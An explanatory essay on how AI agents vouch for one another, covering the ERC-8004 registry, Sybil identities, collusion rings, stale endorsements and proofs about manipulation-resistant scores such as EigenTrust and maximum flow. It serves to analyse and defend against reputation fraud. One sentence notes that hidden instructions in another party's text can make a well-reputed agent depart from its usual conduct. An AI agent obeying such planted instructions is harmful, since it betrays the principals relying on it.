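# Endorsement and reputation among AI agents: manipulation and outdated records

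## How software agents vouch for one another

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that take actions and deal with other parties with little human supervision. Some now buy things from other agents, such as datasets, computing time and translations. The buyer often doesn't know the seller, and one way to judge an unfamiliar seller is to read what others have recorded about it, including ratings, certificates and past payments. An *endorsement* is a statement by one party that another is trustworthy or competent, and *vouching* is the act of making one.

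Suppose a firm that makes garden pumps has an agent that prepares its manuals. The agent needs a German manual translated into Portuguese, which nobody at the firm reads. Two translation agents offer to do the job at the same price. Agent A has 200 ratings that average 98.5 out of 100, and Agent B has 12 that average 88. The firm's agent has never dealt with either.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, argues that a task needs a more trusted agent or more intensive oversight when its result is hard to check, and stricter safeguards when its effects can't be undone. Both conditions apply to the manual. The translation is hard to check, and a mistranslated warning about wet plugs can't be corrected once the manual is in ten thousand boxes. Whoever assigns the translation therefore has to rely mostly on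 the agents' records.

The pump firm is its agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that controls an agent and gains from what it does. A and B also have principals, and the buyer may not know who they are. The buying agent is the *relying party*, the party that reads a record about an agent to decide whether to deal with it.

### Identity, opinion, attestation and stake

A listing for Agent A might show a verified name, an average rating, a security badge and a deposit. These are evidence of different things and should not be added together. An agent can have a proven name, measured software and a large deposit and still translate badly. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, divide the field slightly more finely, into brief (a signed credential), claim (what an agent's own profile asserts), proof, stake, reputation and constraint (limits on what an agent can do, whatever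 its record). They conclude that no single one is enough.

Proof of identity usually means a cryptographic key. B signs its messages with the key, and anyone can check the signature, which an impostor without the key could not produce. A valid signature shows that B holds the same key as the agent that did the twelve earlier jobs, but not who B's principal is, what B may do with the principal's money, whether B still runs the same software, or whether its translations were any good. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a much fuller identity that would link an agent's operator, service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Each of these needs its own evidence.

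A rating is an opinion about how an agent behaved. Its worth depends on whether the rater really dealt with the agent, could judge the result, and reported it honestly. The pump firm would be a poor judge of Portuguese, so its score would mostly reflect speed and tidy formatting. A *credential* is a more formal endorsement, a signed statement that anyone can check without asking its issuer. It may have an expiry date or a means of withdrawal. The signature proves who issued the credential, but the issuer may still have been careless.

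*Attestation* is signed or measured evidence about what software is running. One form relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it loaded. Another is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Either could show that B runs the program it advertises, but not that the program translates well. Hu and Rong point out that an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. If the measured program only forwards text to a model on somebody else's server, the measurement covers only the forwarding, not the model.

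*Stake* is money that an agent or a rater deposits and loses if found to have misbehaved. Suppose an agent gains *g* by cheating and forfeits a deposit *D* with probability *p*. Cheating loses money on average only if *pD* is greater than *g*. With a gain of $100 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the deposit has to exceed $400. Someone must also be able to establish fault, which is hard when the customer cannot understand the work. An intact deposit may mean that the agent did its jobs well, or that nobody caught the bad ones. The penalty also comes after the damage, so it does little to stop an attacker who will accept losing the money.

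### How ERC-8004 is built

A *registry* is a shared list of agent identities and the records attached to them. ERC-8004 is an open standard for such registries on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, where anyone can add entries for a fee and nobody can quietly delete them. People from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the exchange Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first empirical study of the standard, records that it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September it was running on more than twenty networks.

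Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard has three parts. In the Identity Registry, every agent is a numbered token of the kind used for NFTs, which its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a registration file, normally kept outside the blockchain, that lists the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The owner can later point the token to a different file. An earlier draft of the standard states that cryptography ties the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

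The Reputation Registry holds the opinions. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the documentation of a company that runs a search site for these records, sets out the fields of a feedback record. Filled in for Agent B by a satisfied customer, they might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | The agent under review | 4205 |
| Client address | The rater's wallet, taken from the transaction itself | 0x71… |
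| Feedback index | The rater's running count of reviews for this agent | 1 |
| Value and decimals | A number and the position of its decimal point | 850 and 1, meaning 85.0 |
| Two tags | Free text for what the number measures | "quality", "portuguese" |
| Endpoint | The service that the customer used | B's web address |
| File link | A longer report outside the blockchain | Optional |
| File hash | A fingerprint that exposes later edits to the report | Optional |

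Only the original rater can revoke a review, and the review then stays visible, marked as revoked. Anyone can reply to a review. The longer report can name the task and include proof of payment, but both are optional.

The contract, the blockchain program that accepts these records, bars an agent's owner and approved operators from rating that agent. It enforces no other restriction on who may rate. It compares wallet addresses, so an owner can get around the rule by opening another wallet, which takes seconds.

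The earlier specification was stricter and required an agent to authorise each customer before the customer could leave a review. According to the draft, this only partly dealt with spam, since fake customers could still inflate a fake agent's reputation. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one group of developers argued that the requirement held back feedback without improving it. The deployed version drops the requirement, and with it a link, however weak, between a review and a job that the agent had agreed to do. However, the requirement had also let an agent turn away customers it expected to leave bad reviews.

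Two valid live records illustrate what the format accepts. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 14645 on Ethereum, dated the day after launch, has a score of 80, no tags, and the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry," but does not identify a job. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 55140 on Base, another network, shows a score of 83 for "accuracy". The rater reported basing it on reviewing the agent's registration and profile and checking that the agent was present and responsive.

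The Validation Registry would add attestation and stake. An agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own deposit at risk, or verify a proof about the software. The designers wanted stronger checks when more was at risk, so a medical diagnosis would get a stronger check than a pizza order. But Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the three main networks they studied up to May 2026, and Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn the registry to rework it. The official deployment therefore holds only names and opinions, and anyone who wants attestation or stake has to get them elsewhere.

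### From a finished job to the next hire

Say another company hired Agent B last month. Its agent found B in the Identity Registry, sent a text to B's listed address, and paid through x402, a protocol for making payments over web requests. It then submitted the feedback record in the table above, with a linked file containing the payment's transaction number. The blockchain stores the record's number and tags where other programs on it can read them. The link and the hash go into an event log, which outside software has to collect.

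ERC-8004 deliberately provides no official *reputation score*, a number computed from many endorsements, ratings or past transactions. It stores the raw records and offers functions for reading and summarising them, and readers decide which raters count and how much. In the *ERC-8004* thread, one drafter reasoned that nobody would base a decision on a single review, and that everyone would filter and weight the entries in their own way. Another participant feared that one aggregate score would encourage monopoly. A third objected to any universal score, saying that trust is "a vector from Alice to Bob" and also depends on the job. The drafters also considered making proof of payment compulsory, but decided against it because some services are free and some payments happen off the blockchain.

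These arguments are reasonable, but the relying party still has to interpret the records. It must first check the units, because a value might be a quality score or a response time in milliseconds, and an average of the two is meaningless. Quicknode's site keeps only unrevoked records with recognised score-like tags and values between 0 and 100, and averages them separately for each tag. It also counts distinct clients, so that fifty reviews from one customer are not mistaken for reviews from fifty customers, and gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history. Another site could apply quite different rules to the same records.

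The choice of rules can decide who gets the job. Suppose 190 of Agent A's ratings are perfect 100s without proof of payment, and the other 10 come with payment receipts and average 70. Then A's overall average is

(190 × 100 + 10 × 70) / 200 = 98.5.

All 12 of B's ratings come with receipts, and they average 88. A buyer that averages all ratings prefers A by more than ten points, while one that counts only paid jobs prefers B by eighteen. A buyer that counts only raters it has dealt with before may find one review of B and none of A, and it discards a good deal of honest information. Receipts don't exclude every fake rating either, because a principal that owns both the customer's wallet and the agent's can pay itself and lose little more than the fee.

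One could weight each review by the reviewer's reputation. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a proposal for webs of trust among agents, separates how reliable an agent is from how reliably it judges other agents. That seems right, since a good translator can be a poor judge of other translators, but it means the buyer also needs evidence about the reviewers' judgement.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), which describes the commercial system MolTrust from its vendor's perspective, includes a sample permission for a shopping agent. The agent may deal only with counterparties whose trust score is at least 60. It also has a spending cap, a limit of twenty actions an hour and set working hours, and the permission lapses after three months. Software can easily apply a cut-off like this. But it excludes a seller scoring 59 while allowing one scoring 61, and it gives anyone who wants to fake a record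 an exact score to aim for.

Suppose the pump firm sets its threshold at 80. Under the plain average, both agents pass and A wins the work. The payment filter removes A, so B gets it instead. Whether a score of 88 is good enough depends on what could go wrong. Hu and Rong would let a modest reputation threshold help qualify agents for small, reversible transactions. For consequential ones, they would use reputation to rank the eligible agents, but never as a substitute for proof. On that view, B might draft the manual, but someone who reads Portuguese should check the safety page before it is printed.

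### Manufactured and outdated records

Agent A's 190 unpaid ratings could have come from satisfied users of a free trial or from A's own principal. A *Sybil identity* is one of several identities secretly run by the same principal, as when A's owner opens 190 wallets and praises A from each. A *collusion ring* is a group of identities, with one principal or several, that agree to rate each other up or a rival down. For example, A and four other translation agents might trade perfect scores and give B zeros. *Whitewashing* is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, as when A botches a contract, disappears, and returns as Agent C with no ratings.

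Honest records can also mislead. The *scope* of an endorsement is the set of tasks, tools and permissions that the agent earned it for or the endorser meant it to cover. If B earned its 88 on restaurant menus, the score is weak evidence of how well it handles electrical warnings. A *stale endorsement* was accurate when made but no longer describes the agent. For example, B's owner switched to a cheaper model last Tuesday, and all twelve ratings are older than that. The payment filter can't detect this because every receipt is genuine.

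Long before software agents existed, sellers bought fake reviews and restaurants kept their stars after the chef left. But a human fraudster has to find accomplices or invent convincing people, while an agent's principal needs only more wallets. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. As one remedy, a developer in the forum thread proposed requiring a deposit for every registration, so that ten thousand fake agents would tie up ten thousand deposits. However, honest newcomers would also have to pay the deposit, and the rich could afford more deposits.

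If two hundred customers who have never met all praise a translator, their agreement is evidence that the translator is good, because any of them could have disagreed. Praise from two hundred copies of one agent, with the same principal and instructions, amounts to one opinion. Even if nobody has told the copies to lie, they can share a blind spot, and all of them may miss the same mistranslated warning.

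An agent's owner can replace its model, rewrite its instructions or sell its identity in seconds. When an owner transfers an ERC-8004 token, the contract clears the agent's payout wallet, but the reputation passes to the new owner. Singh advises readers to check the ownership history first, and adds that "last month's feedback describes last month's agent." An agent can also misbehave without any change to its software. Hu and Rong note that hidden instructions in text from another party can make a well-reputed agent depart from its usual conduct.

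In the forum thread, a developer who wrote an earlier Ethereum standard went further, questioning the use of ratings because an agent given the same task twice will almost never produce the same result. That seems too strong. Human translators do not produce the same text twice either, and a rating needs only to indicate the odds of good work next time. A rating becomes misleading when those odds change and it is not updated. Hu and Rong recommend reassessing trust whenever an agent gets new model weights or a new owner, or suffers a security breach. In ERC-8004, the token's transfer history shows a change of owner. The feedback record has no field for the model version, so a change of model is recorded there only if someone adds it to the tags or the linked file.

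## What proofs show about fake identities and mutual praise

Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proved results about whether any scoring rule can withstand Sybil identities, such as 190 wallets with one owner. They began with file-sharing networks, where strangers downloaded files from each other and some of the files were decoys.

Reputation systems without proven resistance to manipulation usually rely on secrecy. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) notes that many depend on hidden algorithms, low stakes or side information about malicious users, and likens this to cryptography before it had much theory. A hidden algorithm is hard to keep secret when the ratings are on a public blockchain, because an attacker can add fake records and see how its score changes.

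### One party, many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer that communicates with others only through messages on a shared network. Each message comes from an identity, which may be just a cryptographic key. The computer should accept one identity per party. Honest parties present only one, but dishonest parties present as many as they can.

Without an authority to certify identities, two identities can directly prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. A computer checking them can therefore set a test that uses up a scarce resource, such as sending each identity a different puzzle to solve within a minute. Douceur proves that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ identities. If the test has to admit a laptop, someone with the computing power of 5,000 laptops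 can pass as 5,000 identities. The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass under one name and then reuse the same machine under the next, as often as it likes.

A registration fee avoids the timing problem because nobody can spend the same dollar twice, but a rich attacker can still buy more identities than a poor newcomer can. A refundable deposit is weaker if the attacker can withdraw it from one identity and reuse it for another while the first identity's ratings still count.

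Douceur's result on vouching applies most directly to endorsements. Suppose the computer also accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who control *q* accepted identities can then add as many more as they like. If *q* is 3, an attacker has to meet the full entry requirement only three times, because those three identities can vouch for all the rest. A higher *q* means the attacker must meet that requirement more times, but honest newcomers then need more identities to vouch for them too.

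Vouching can fail even when every voucher is honest. Suppose 1,000 honest participants each run their own tests at different times, and an identity needs five vouchers to be accepted. An attacker with one laptop can divide the participants into 200 groups of five and present a different identity to each group. Each of the 200 identities then has five honest vouchers who ran the test properly.

Douceur concludes that resource tests work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of parties required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. No large open network meets these conditions, so the remaining option is certification by an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur doesn't say how the authority would ensure that each party gets only one identity.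 In practice, somebody has to check identities by hand or in person, which is slow and costly, and somebody has to cancel lost and stolen ones. An authority for AI agents would presumably have to count the people or firms behind the agents rather than the agents themselves, since a firm can have good reasons to run fifty agents.

### EigenTrust and a ring of two

If fake identities can join a system, the damage they do depends on how it turns their ratings into scores. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a score that gives more weight to praise from more trusted participants.

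Each participant scores every other participant by subtracting its bad experiences with them from its good ones, and sets any negative score to zero. It then divides each score by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This stops an attacker from giving an accomplice a million points. However, the method can't distinguish a stranger from a known cheat, because both get zero.

The final scores solve the equation

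t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- **t** is the list of scores, one for each participant, which add up to 1.
- **C** is the table of shares. Each row records how one participant divides its trust among the others.
- **Cᵀ** is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by t adds up the trust that each participant receives, with every rater's share weighted by the rater's own score.
- **p** is a second list that adds up to 1, divided among a few *pre-trusted* participants, whom the designers have chosen in advance. Everyone else has zero in it.
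- **a** is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of all trust that returns to the pre-trusted participants at each step.

Kamvar and colleagues also describe the score in terms of a random walk. At each step, the walker usually moves to someone the current participant trusts, but with probability *a* it jumps back to a pre-trusted participant. A participant's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

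Take four agents, A, B, X and Y, and set a = 0.2. (This A and B have nothing to do with the two translators.) A is the only pre-trusted agent, and gives all its trust to B. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to X, which once did a small job for it. If X passes all its trust back to A, the equations are

t_A = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9 t_B + t_X)

t_B = 0.8 t_A

t_X = 0.8 × 0.1 t_B

and the solution is 53.6% for A, 42.9% for B and 3.4% for X. Nobody trusts Y, so it has nothing. X would get the same 3.4% if it rated nobody, because EigenTrust treats a participant without opinions as trusting the pre-trusted ones.

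Now let X and Y trust only each other. At each step the pair receives 0.08 t_B through B's link and keeps 80% of what it already had. The other 20% goes back to A. The pair's total, R, therefore settles where

R = 0.8R + 0.08 t_B,

or R = 0.4 t_B. B's own score is now 37.7%, so the pair holds 15.1%, of which X has 8.4% and Y has 6.7%. B's opinion of X is the same as before, and Y may be nothing more than a second wallet of X's owner. The walker wanders into the pair through B's link and then goes back and forth between X and Y until it happens to jump.

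The equation for R is the same for a ring of two hundred members that trust only one another, so extra members don't increase the ring's total. If B withdraws its 10%, the equation becomes R = 0.8R, and the ring has nothing however warmly its members praise each other. EigenTrust thus limits a ring by the trust that outsiders give it, multiplied by a factor that depends on *a*:

| a | X's score if it passes trust to A | Total for X and Y if they trust only each other |
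|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 48.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 3.2% |

A high *a* holds the ring down, but it also halves an honest X's score and ties everyone's standing more closely to A.

Kamvar and colleagues tested the score in simulated networks where up to 70% of participants were malicious and served only fake files. Fake files made up about 10% of downloads, compared with 5% from ordinary mistakes in a network with no malicious participants. The attackers in that test did not know each other beforehand, but Kamvar and colleagues report that the score also works well against an organised collective of the same size. These results assume that the scores are calculated correctly. In the version without a central computer, several participants calculate each score and take a majority vote, and a collective with more than 40% of the network could change the result.

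### Why a score cannot treat everyone alike

EigenTrust needs someone to choose A in advance. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no score can resist Sybil identities without some favouritism of this kind. They call a score *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that two agents who swap places in the pattern also swap scores. A plain average is symmetric, and so is an average that gives more weight to raters with many reviews.

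The proof starts with a market of 50 agents in which W scores higher than V. V opens 50 new wallets, one to imitate each agent, and makes them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The new wallets form a second network, identical to the first but not linked to it, in which V owns the copy of W. Because W and its copy hold the same position in their networks, a symmetric score must give them the same value. V, which ranked below W, now owns an identity that ties with W.

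The only symmetric scores that escape this argument are those that rate everybody equally, which don't help anyone choose a translator. The argument copies the whole market to rule out every other symmetric formula at once. A much smaller attack is usually enough against a particular formula. Loiseau's lecture notes *Network Economics* (2016), which draw on the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2011), give the stronger theorem that no symmetric score is safe even when the attacker can add only one identity. This theorem covers PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages.

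Payment receipts raise the cost of the attack but don't escape the theorem, since V's imitations can pay one another as well.

Favouring someone is necessary to prevent manipulation, but it isn't enough. EigenTrust with A as its seed is not symmetric because it favours A, yet X still raised its own score from 3.4% to 8.4% by adding one partner.

### Maximum flow

Altman and Tennenholtz (2010) distinguish *global* rankings, which are the same for everyone, from *personalized* ones, which vary by viewer. EigenTrust is global. Cheng and Friedman found conditions under which scores computed from one party's viewpoint resist Sybil identities. *Maximum flow* is the standard example of such a score.

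Suppose the pump firm has dealt with a printer's agent, which it would trust with up to $500, and a shipper's agent, which it would trust with up to $300. The printer's agent would trust a translator, S, with up to $200, and the shipper's agent would trust S with up to $400. The maximum flow from the firm to S is the most that can pass through the whole network without exceeding the limit on any link. Each route can carry only as much as its smallest limit allows, which is $200 through the printer's agent and $300 through the shipper's. The maximum flow, and so the firm's score for S, is $500.

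S now opens 1,000 wallets, and each declares that it would trust S with a million dollars. The declarations make no difference, because every path of trust from the firm to those wallets goes through S. S can extend trust to a wallet, but no more than $500 of the firm's trust can reach it. Copying the whole market fails too, because no path of trust leads from the firm to the copy. Loiseau calls this property *value-sybilproof*, meaning that none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker did before.

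An agent can still overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose that in another market a buyer trusts S with $500 and a rival, W, with $100, while S trusts W with $500. W's maximum flow is $600 and S's is $500. If S withdraws its trust from W, W falls to $100 and S moves ahead without opening any new wallets. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as safe for values but not for ranks. PathRank, which ranks agents by the single best path of trust to them, is safe for both. Anyone whose best path runs through S already ranks below S, so S gains nothing by cutting the path. PathRank's disadvantage is that ten independent recommendations count for no more than the best one.

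### Adding up all the identities

An attacker that can use a thousand identities may not need any one of them to score higher than before. In the pump firm's network, each of the 1,000 wallets can have a maximum flow of $500 when the firm scores them one at a time. Together with S, they have $500,500 of trust, all based on the $500 that S earned.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore define an attack's profit as the sum of the scores of all the attacker's identities. Its cost is the score the attacker earned through real work, which they calculate by merging those identities into one and ignoring what they did for each other. An attack is *strongly beneficial* if it yields a profit at no cost, or if the ratio of profit to cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. It is *weakly beneficial* if the ratio stays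 below some fixed number. In the example, the ratio is 1,001 and rises with every new wallet, so maximum flow fails this test even though it passes the value test.

Stannat and colleagues also describe maximum flow as safe for ranks, which seems to contradict Loiseau. Their result differs because their attacker may add identities and links but may not withdraw trust from a rival.

An earlier proof also fails under the new definitions. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that any score with three reasonable properties lets an attacker take work for free. But the attacker in their example had first done some real work for an honest party, which they didn't subtract from the attacker's gain. When that work is counted, the attack is at most weakly beneficial. Stannat and colleagues then restored the impossibility result by adding the condition that creating more Sybil identities doesn't lower the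 scores of the existing ones. Many existing systems, including maximum flow, meet this condition.

They also proved a positive result by turning this condition around. A score resists strongly beneficial attacks if it has the following properties:

- An agent gets a positive score only if a path of real dealings connects it to the viewer.
- Any number of Sybil identities side by side behind one attacker get no more in total than one of them would.
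- In a chain of Sybil identities, the total stays finite however long the chain.
- An extra path to an agent adds no more than it would if it were the only path.
- Trust along a path cannot exceed its weakest link.

The pump firm could get the second property by calculating a single flow to all the translators at once. S and its thousand wallets would then have to share $500.

This kind of resistance can still allow large losses. The fixed number may be large. If it is 50, an attacker who does $100 of honest work can steal $5,000. Profit is also measured in score, which may not match what the attacker can take. Stannat and colleagues give the example of personalized PageRank, whose scores can never add up to more than 1, so no attack can make them grow without limit. But an attacker with one Sybil identity, and two very heavy links between itself and that identity, can still take far more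 work than it contributed. The same problem applies to X and Y in the EigenTrust example. Their 15.1% causes a small loss if it brings them 15.1% of one day's jobs, but a large one if it is enough to win a job every day.

The bound on side-by-side identities also penalises honest agents, as Stannat and colleagues acknowledge. If an agency introduces five excellent translators to the market, the five have to share what one would have got alone.

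### When trust passes through a third party

All these scores let one party trust another through intermediaries. Resnick and Sami (2009) studied the drawbacks of this, using a model in which every party keeps a trust account for every other party. If a buyer's balance for a seller covers what the buyer could lose, they can deal directly. Otherwise they may be able to deal through a chain of accounts.

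Suppose a job from S puts $150 of the pump firm's money at risk. The firm has no account for S, but its account for the printer's agent holds $500, and that agent's account for S holds $200. If S cheats, the firm deducts $150 from its account for the printer's agent, and the printer's agent deducts $150 from its account for S. The printer's agent therefore loses standing with the firm over a job it took no part in.

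Resnick and Sami proved that any protocol that is safe against Sybil identities will sometimes reduce the total stock of trust, even through deals that are profitable on average. Indirect trust makes more deals possible, but it also gives an attacker more to exploit. A community may therefore do better to limit indirect trust than to use it wherever a chain of trust exists.

*Why isn't trust transitive?*, a position paper, objects to passing trust along at all, because B can then add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's awareness. The pump firm, for example, trusts the printer's agent to print manuals, but hasn't agreed to trust the agents that the printer's agent trusts. Kamvar and colleagues assume that participants who are honest about their files will probably be honest about other participants too. That may be true of honesty, but being good at a job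 doesn't make a participant a good judge of others.

### Praise between real parties

The theorems limit what one party can gain by pretending to be many, but they give much weaker protection against two real parties that agree to praise each other.

In the pump firm's network, S and the printer's agent each have a maximum flow of $500. They agree that the printer's agent will raise its stated trust in S from $200 to $500, and that S will state that it trusts the printer's agent with $300. S can then receive $500 through the printer's agent and $300 through the shipper, for a total of $800. The printer's agent still has its original $500, and another $300 reaches it through the shipper and S, so its total is also $800. Both have gained 60% by stating more trust in each other, without opening any fake wallets. They can't go above $800, because that is all the trust the firm has given out.

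If S had instead done several good jobs for the printer, and the printer for S, the links and the scores would be the same. So no formula that uses only the links can distinguish the deal from an honest working relationship. Douceur's certifying authority wouldn't help either, since it would correctly certify both parties as real and distinct. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the network, such as the translations themselves.

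The trust accounts of Resnick and Sami offer some deterrence. If the firm reaches S through the printer's agent and S cheats, the printer's agent loses part of its own balance for having falsely praised S. But the firm has to notice the cheating, and the deterrent is weaker if the printer's agent can easily replace its identity.

Kamvar and colleagues simulate a related attack. One group of participants serves only genuine files and passes the trust it earns to a second group, which serves only fake ones. Every good rating of the first group is accurate, but the trust from those ratings still goes to the group serving fake files.

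Cheng and Friedman's model also represents the network of ratings at a single moment, so a score can be Sybil-proof and still badly out of date.

### The price of resistance

An EigenTrust newcomer starts with a score of zero, the same score as a participant whom everybody dislikes. This is deliberate, so that a cheat gains nothing by whitewashing (rejoining under a new identity). But if buyers always choose sellers with positive scores, no newcomer ever gets a first job. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a 10% chance of choosing a participant with a score of zero. They chose that figure from experience, as a compromise between giving honest newcomers a start and giving malicious participants another chance to cheat.

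Even when no one cheats, the rule for choosing who answers a request affects how evenly the requests are spread. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest participants and always sent requests to the most trusted one that could answer. One participant pulled ahead, got more requests because it was ahead, and was on course to take nearly every request it could serve. A different participant led in each run, so much of the lead was due to luck. When they instead chose participants with probability proportional to their trust, the same participant handled only 8% of requests.

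The choice of seeds matters even more. If X replaces A as the pre-trusted agent in the four-agent example with the ring, and every rating stays the same, X has 55.6% of all trust and Y has 44.4%, while A and B have none. A and B also gave nearly all their trust to each other, so they had looked like the honest pair only because A was the seed. Kamvar and colleagues say that the pre-trusted participants are essential and that none may belong to a malicious collective. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and leave better selection methods to others.

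In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture but do not prove that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. Douceur's authority and EigenTrust's seeds fit the conjecture, since both resist Sybil attacks by trusting somebody from the start.

Maximum flow uses each buyer as its own seed, which seems to avoid the problem only for buyers that already have some relationships. If the pump firm had never dealt with the printer or the shipper, its maximum flow to every translator would be zero. It would have to measure flow from a better-connected party, such as a large marketplace, whose own business relationships would then affect who translates the manual.

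## When it pays an agent to spend its good name

A record can mislead even when every rating in it is honest. Suppose a translation agent does 200 jobs well and receives 200 accurate ratings. Its owner then takes payment in advance for another twenty jobs, delivers nothing, and returns the next day under a new name. The buyers were reasonable to read the ratings, but the owner had done good work only because a good name brought in more jobs. Eventually, the owner could make more money by taking the advance payments and abandoning the name than by keeping it.

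*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes two reasons why a seller's past sales might predict its next one. Sellers may differ in skill, which buyers can't see directly but can gradually infer from results. Or every seller may be able to choose between doing the job well and doing it badly, and do it well to protect future sales. A long record is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of future honesty, which depends on what the seller stands to gain next time.

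### Why free names hurt newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market where anyone can take a new name at no cost. In each round, traders meet in random pairs, and each trader either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a trader with a new name looks the same as a genuine newcomer. After each round some traders leave, and the same number of newcomers replace them.

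If names were permanent, traders could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round. This rule fails if traders can change names at will, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and find another partner willing to cooperate. Traders could instead agree to end all cooperation permanently after a single act of cheating. In theory that would deter everyone, but a single typing error or malicious participant would then end cooperation for the whole market.

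A sturdier rule makes newcomers pay dues. A newcomer who meets a veteran has to cooperate, while the veteran sometimes cheats. Say a tenth of the traders leave after each round, and veterans collect dues in a fraction *q* of rounds. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1. It has a 90% chance of still being in the market next round, when it must return as a newcomer. In a round with dues, it then has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran and losing 1 instead of earning 1, and a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer and earning 1 instead of the 2 it could have taken as a veteran. The expected loss is

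0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q,

so cheating stops paying once *q* reaches about 58%.

Veterans cheat honest newcomers too. In any round, 9% of traders are veterans facing a newcomer, and they cheat 58% of the time. Each time, the pair earns 1 less than it would have by cooperating, so average earnings fall by about 5.3%. If a fifth of the traders left after each round, the loss would be 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large market where names are free and traders occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to want to keep their names, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to move money from newcomers to veterans. Starting newcomers on small jobs with each other wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

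A newcomer's dues need not involve literal cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and traders of playing cards who must send their card first if they have no reputation. A new translation agent might have to work at a discount however good it is. Kamvar and colleagues chose to start newcomers to EigenTrust at zero, but participants in a market where new names are free can hardly avoid distrusting newcomers.

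An entry fee can replace the dues, since a cheat who returns has to pay it again. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude everyone else. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy traders who mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With 10% turnover, the fee must exceed about 111 to deter a wealthy cheat, but a poor trader stays ten rounds on average and earns only 10, so poor traders would not join.

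"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends letting each trader commit to one name. An intermediary checks a trader's real identity and issues at most one *once-in-a-lifetime identifier* for each market. The trader disguises a new cryptographic key, the intermediary signs it, and the trader then removes the disguise, so the intermediary doesn't learn which name the trader will use. Traders cooperate with holders of these identifiers and distrust everyone else, which restores full cooperation without entry fees. The scheme needs a certifying authority, as Douceur thought unavoidable, but the authority doesn't have to know what anyone does with the name. Someone also has to decide how broad each market is. In a broader market, a bad record follows its owner further, but so does information that the owner would reasonably want to keep separate.

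### Names for sale

Traders in this model don't know when they will leave. A seller who knows it is in its last week has no future sales to protect, unless it can sell its name. Friedman and Resnick point to later work by the economist Steven Tadelis, in which the chance to sell a name privately keeps a departing seller honest, although the record then stays in use after the seller who earned it has left.

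In *What's in a Name?* (1997), Tadelis studied firms whose only asset is a name and whose customers can't see changes of ownership. He proved that someone will always buy such names, and that the buyers can't all be good sellers. If they were, customers would pay a high price to anyone with a good name, and bad sellers would want one too. Bad sellers also have their own reason to buy a good name, since they would struggle to earn one by their work. In his *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so the market looks sensible from outside even though poor sellers own some of the best names.

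A good name may still be worth buying even if customers can see the sale. *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) presents a different model, in which customers see that a firm has changed hands. This gives them a reason to leave, but in equilibrium they believe that the new owner is good too, and the reputation keeps its price. They are right in this model because good owners are the ones who buy good firms. Anyone who sees that an ERC-8004 identity has changed hands would need some reason to believe that its buyer is also good.

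### The choice between honest work and theft

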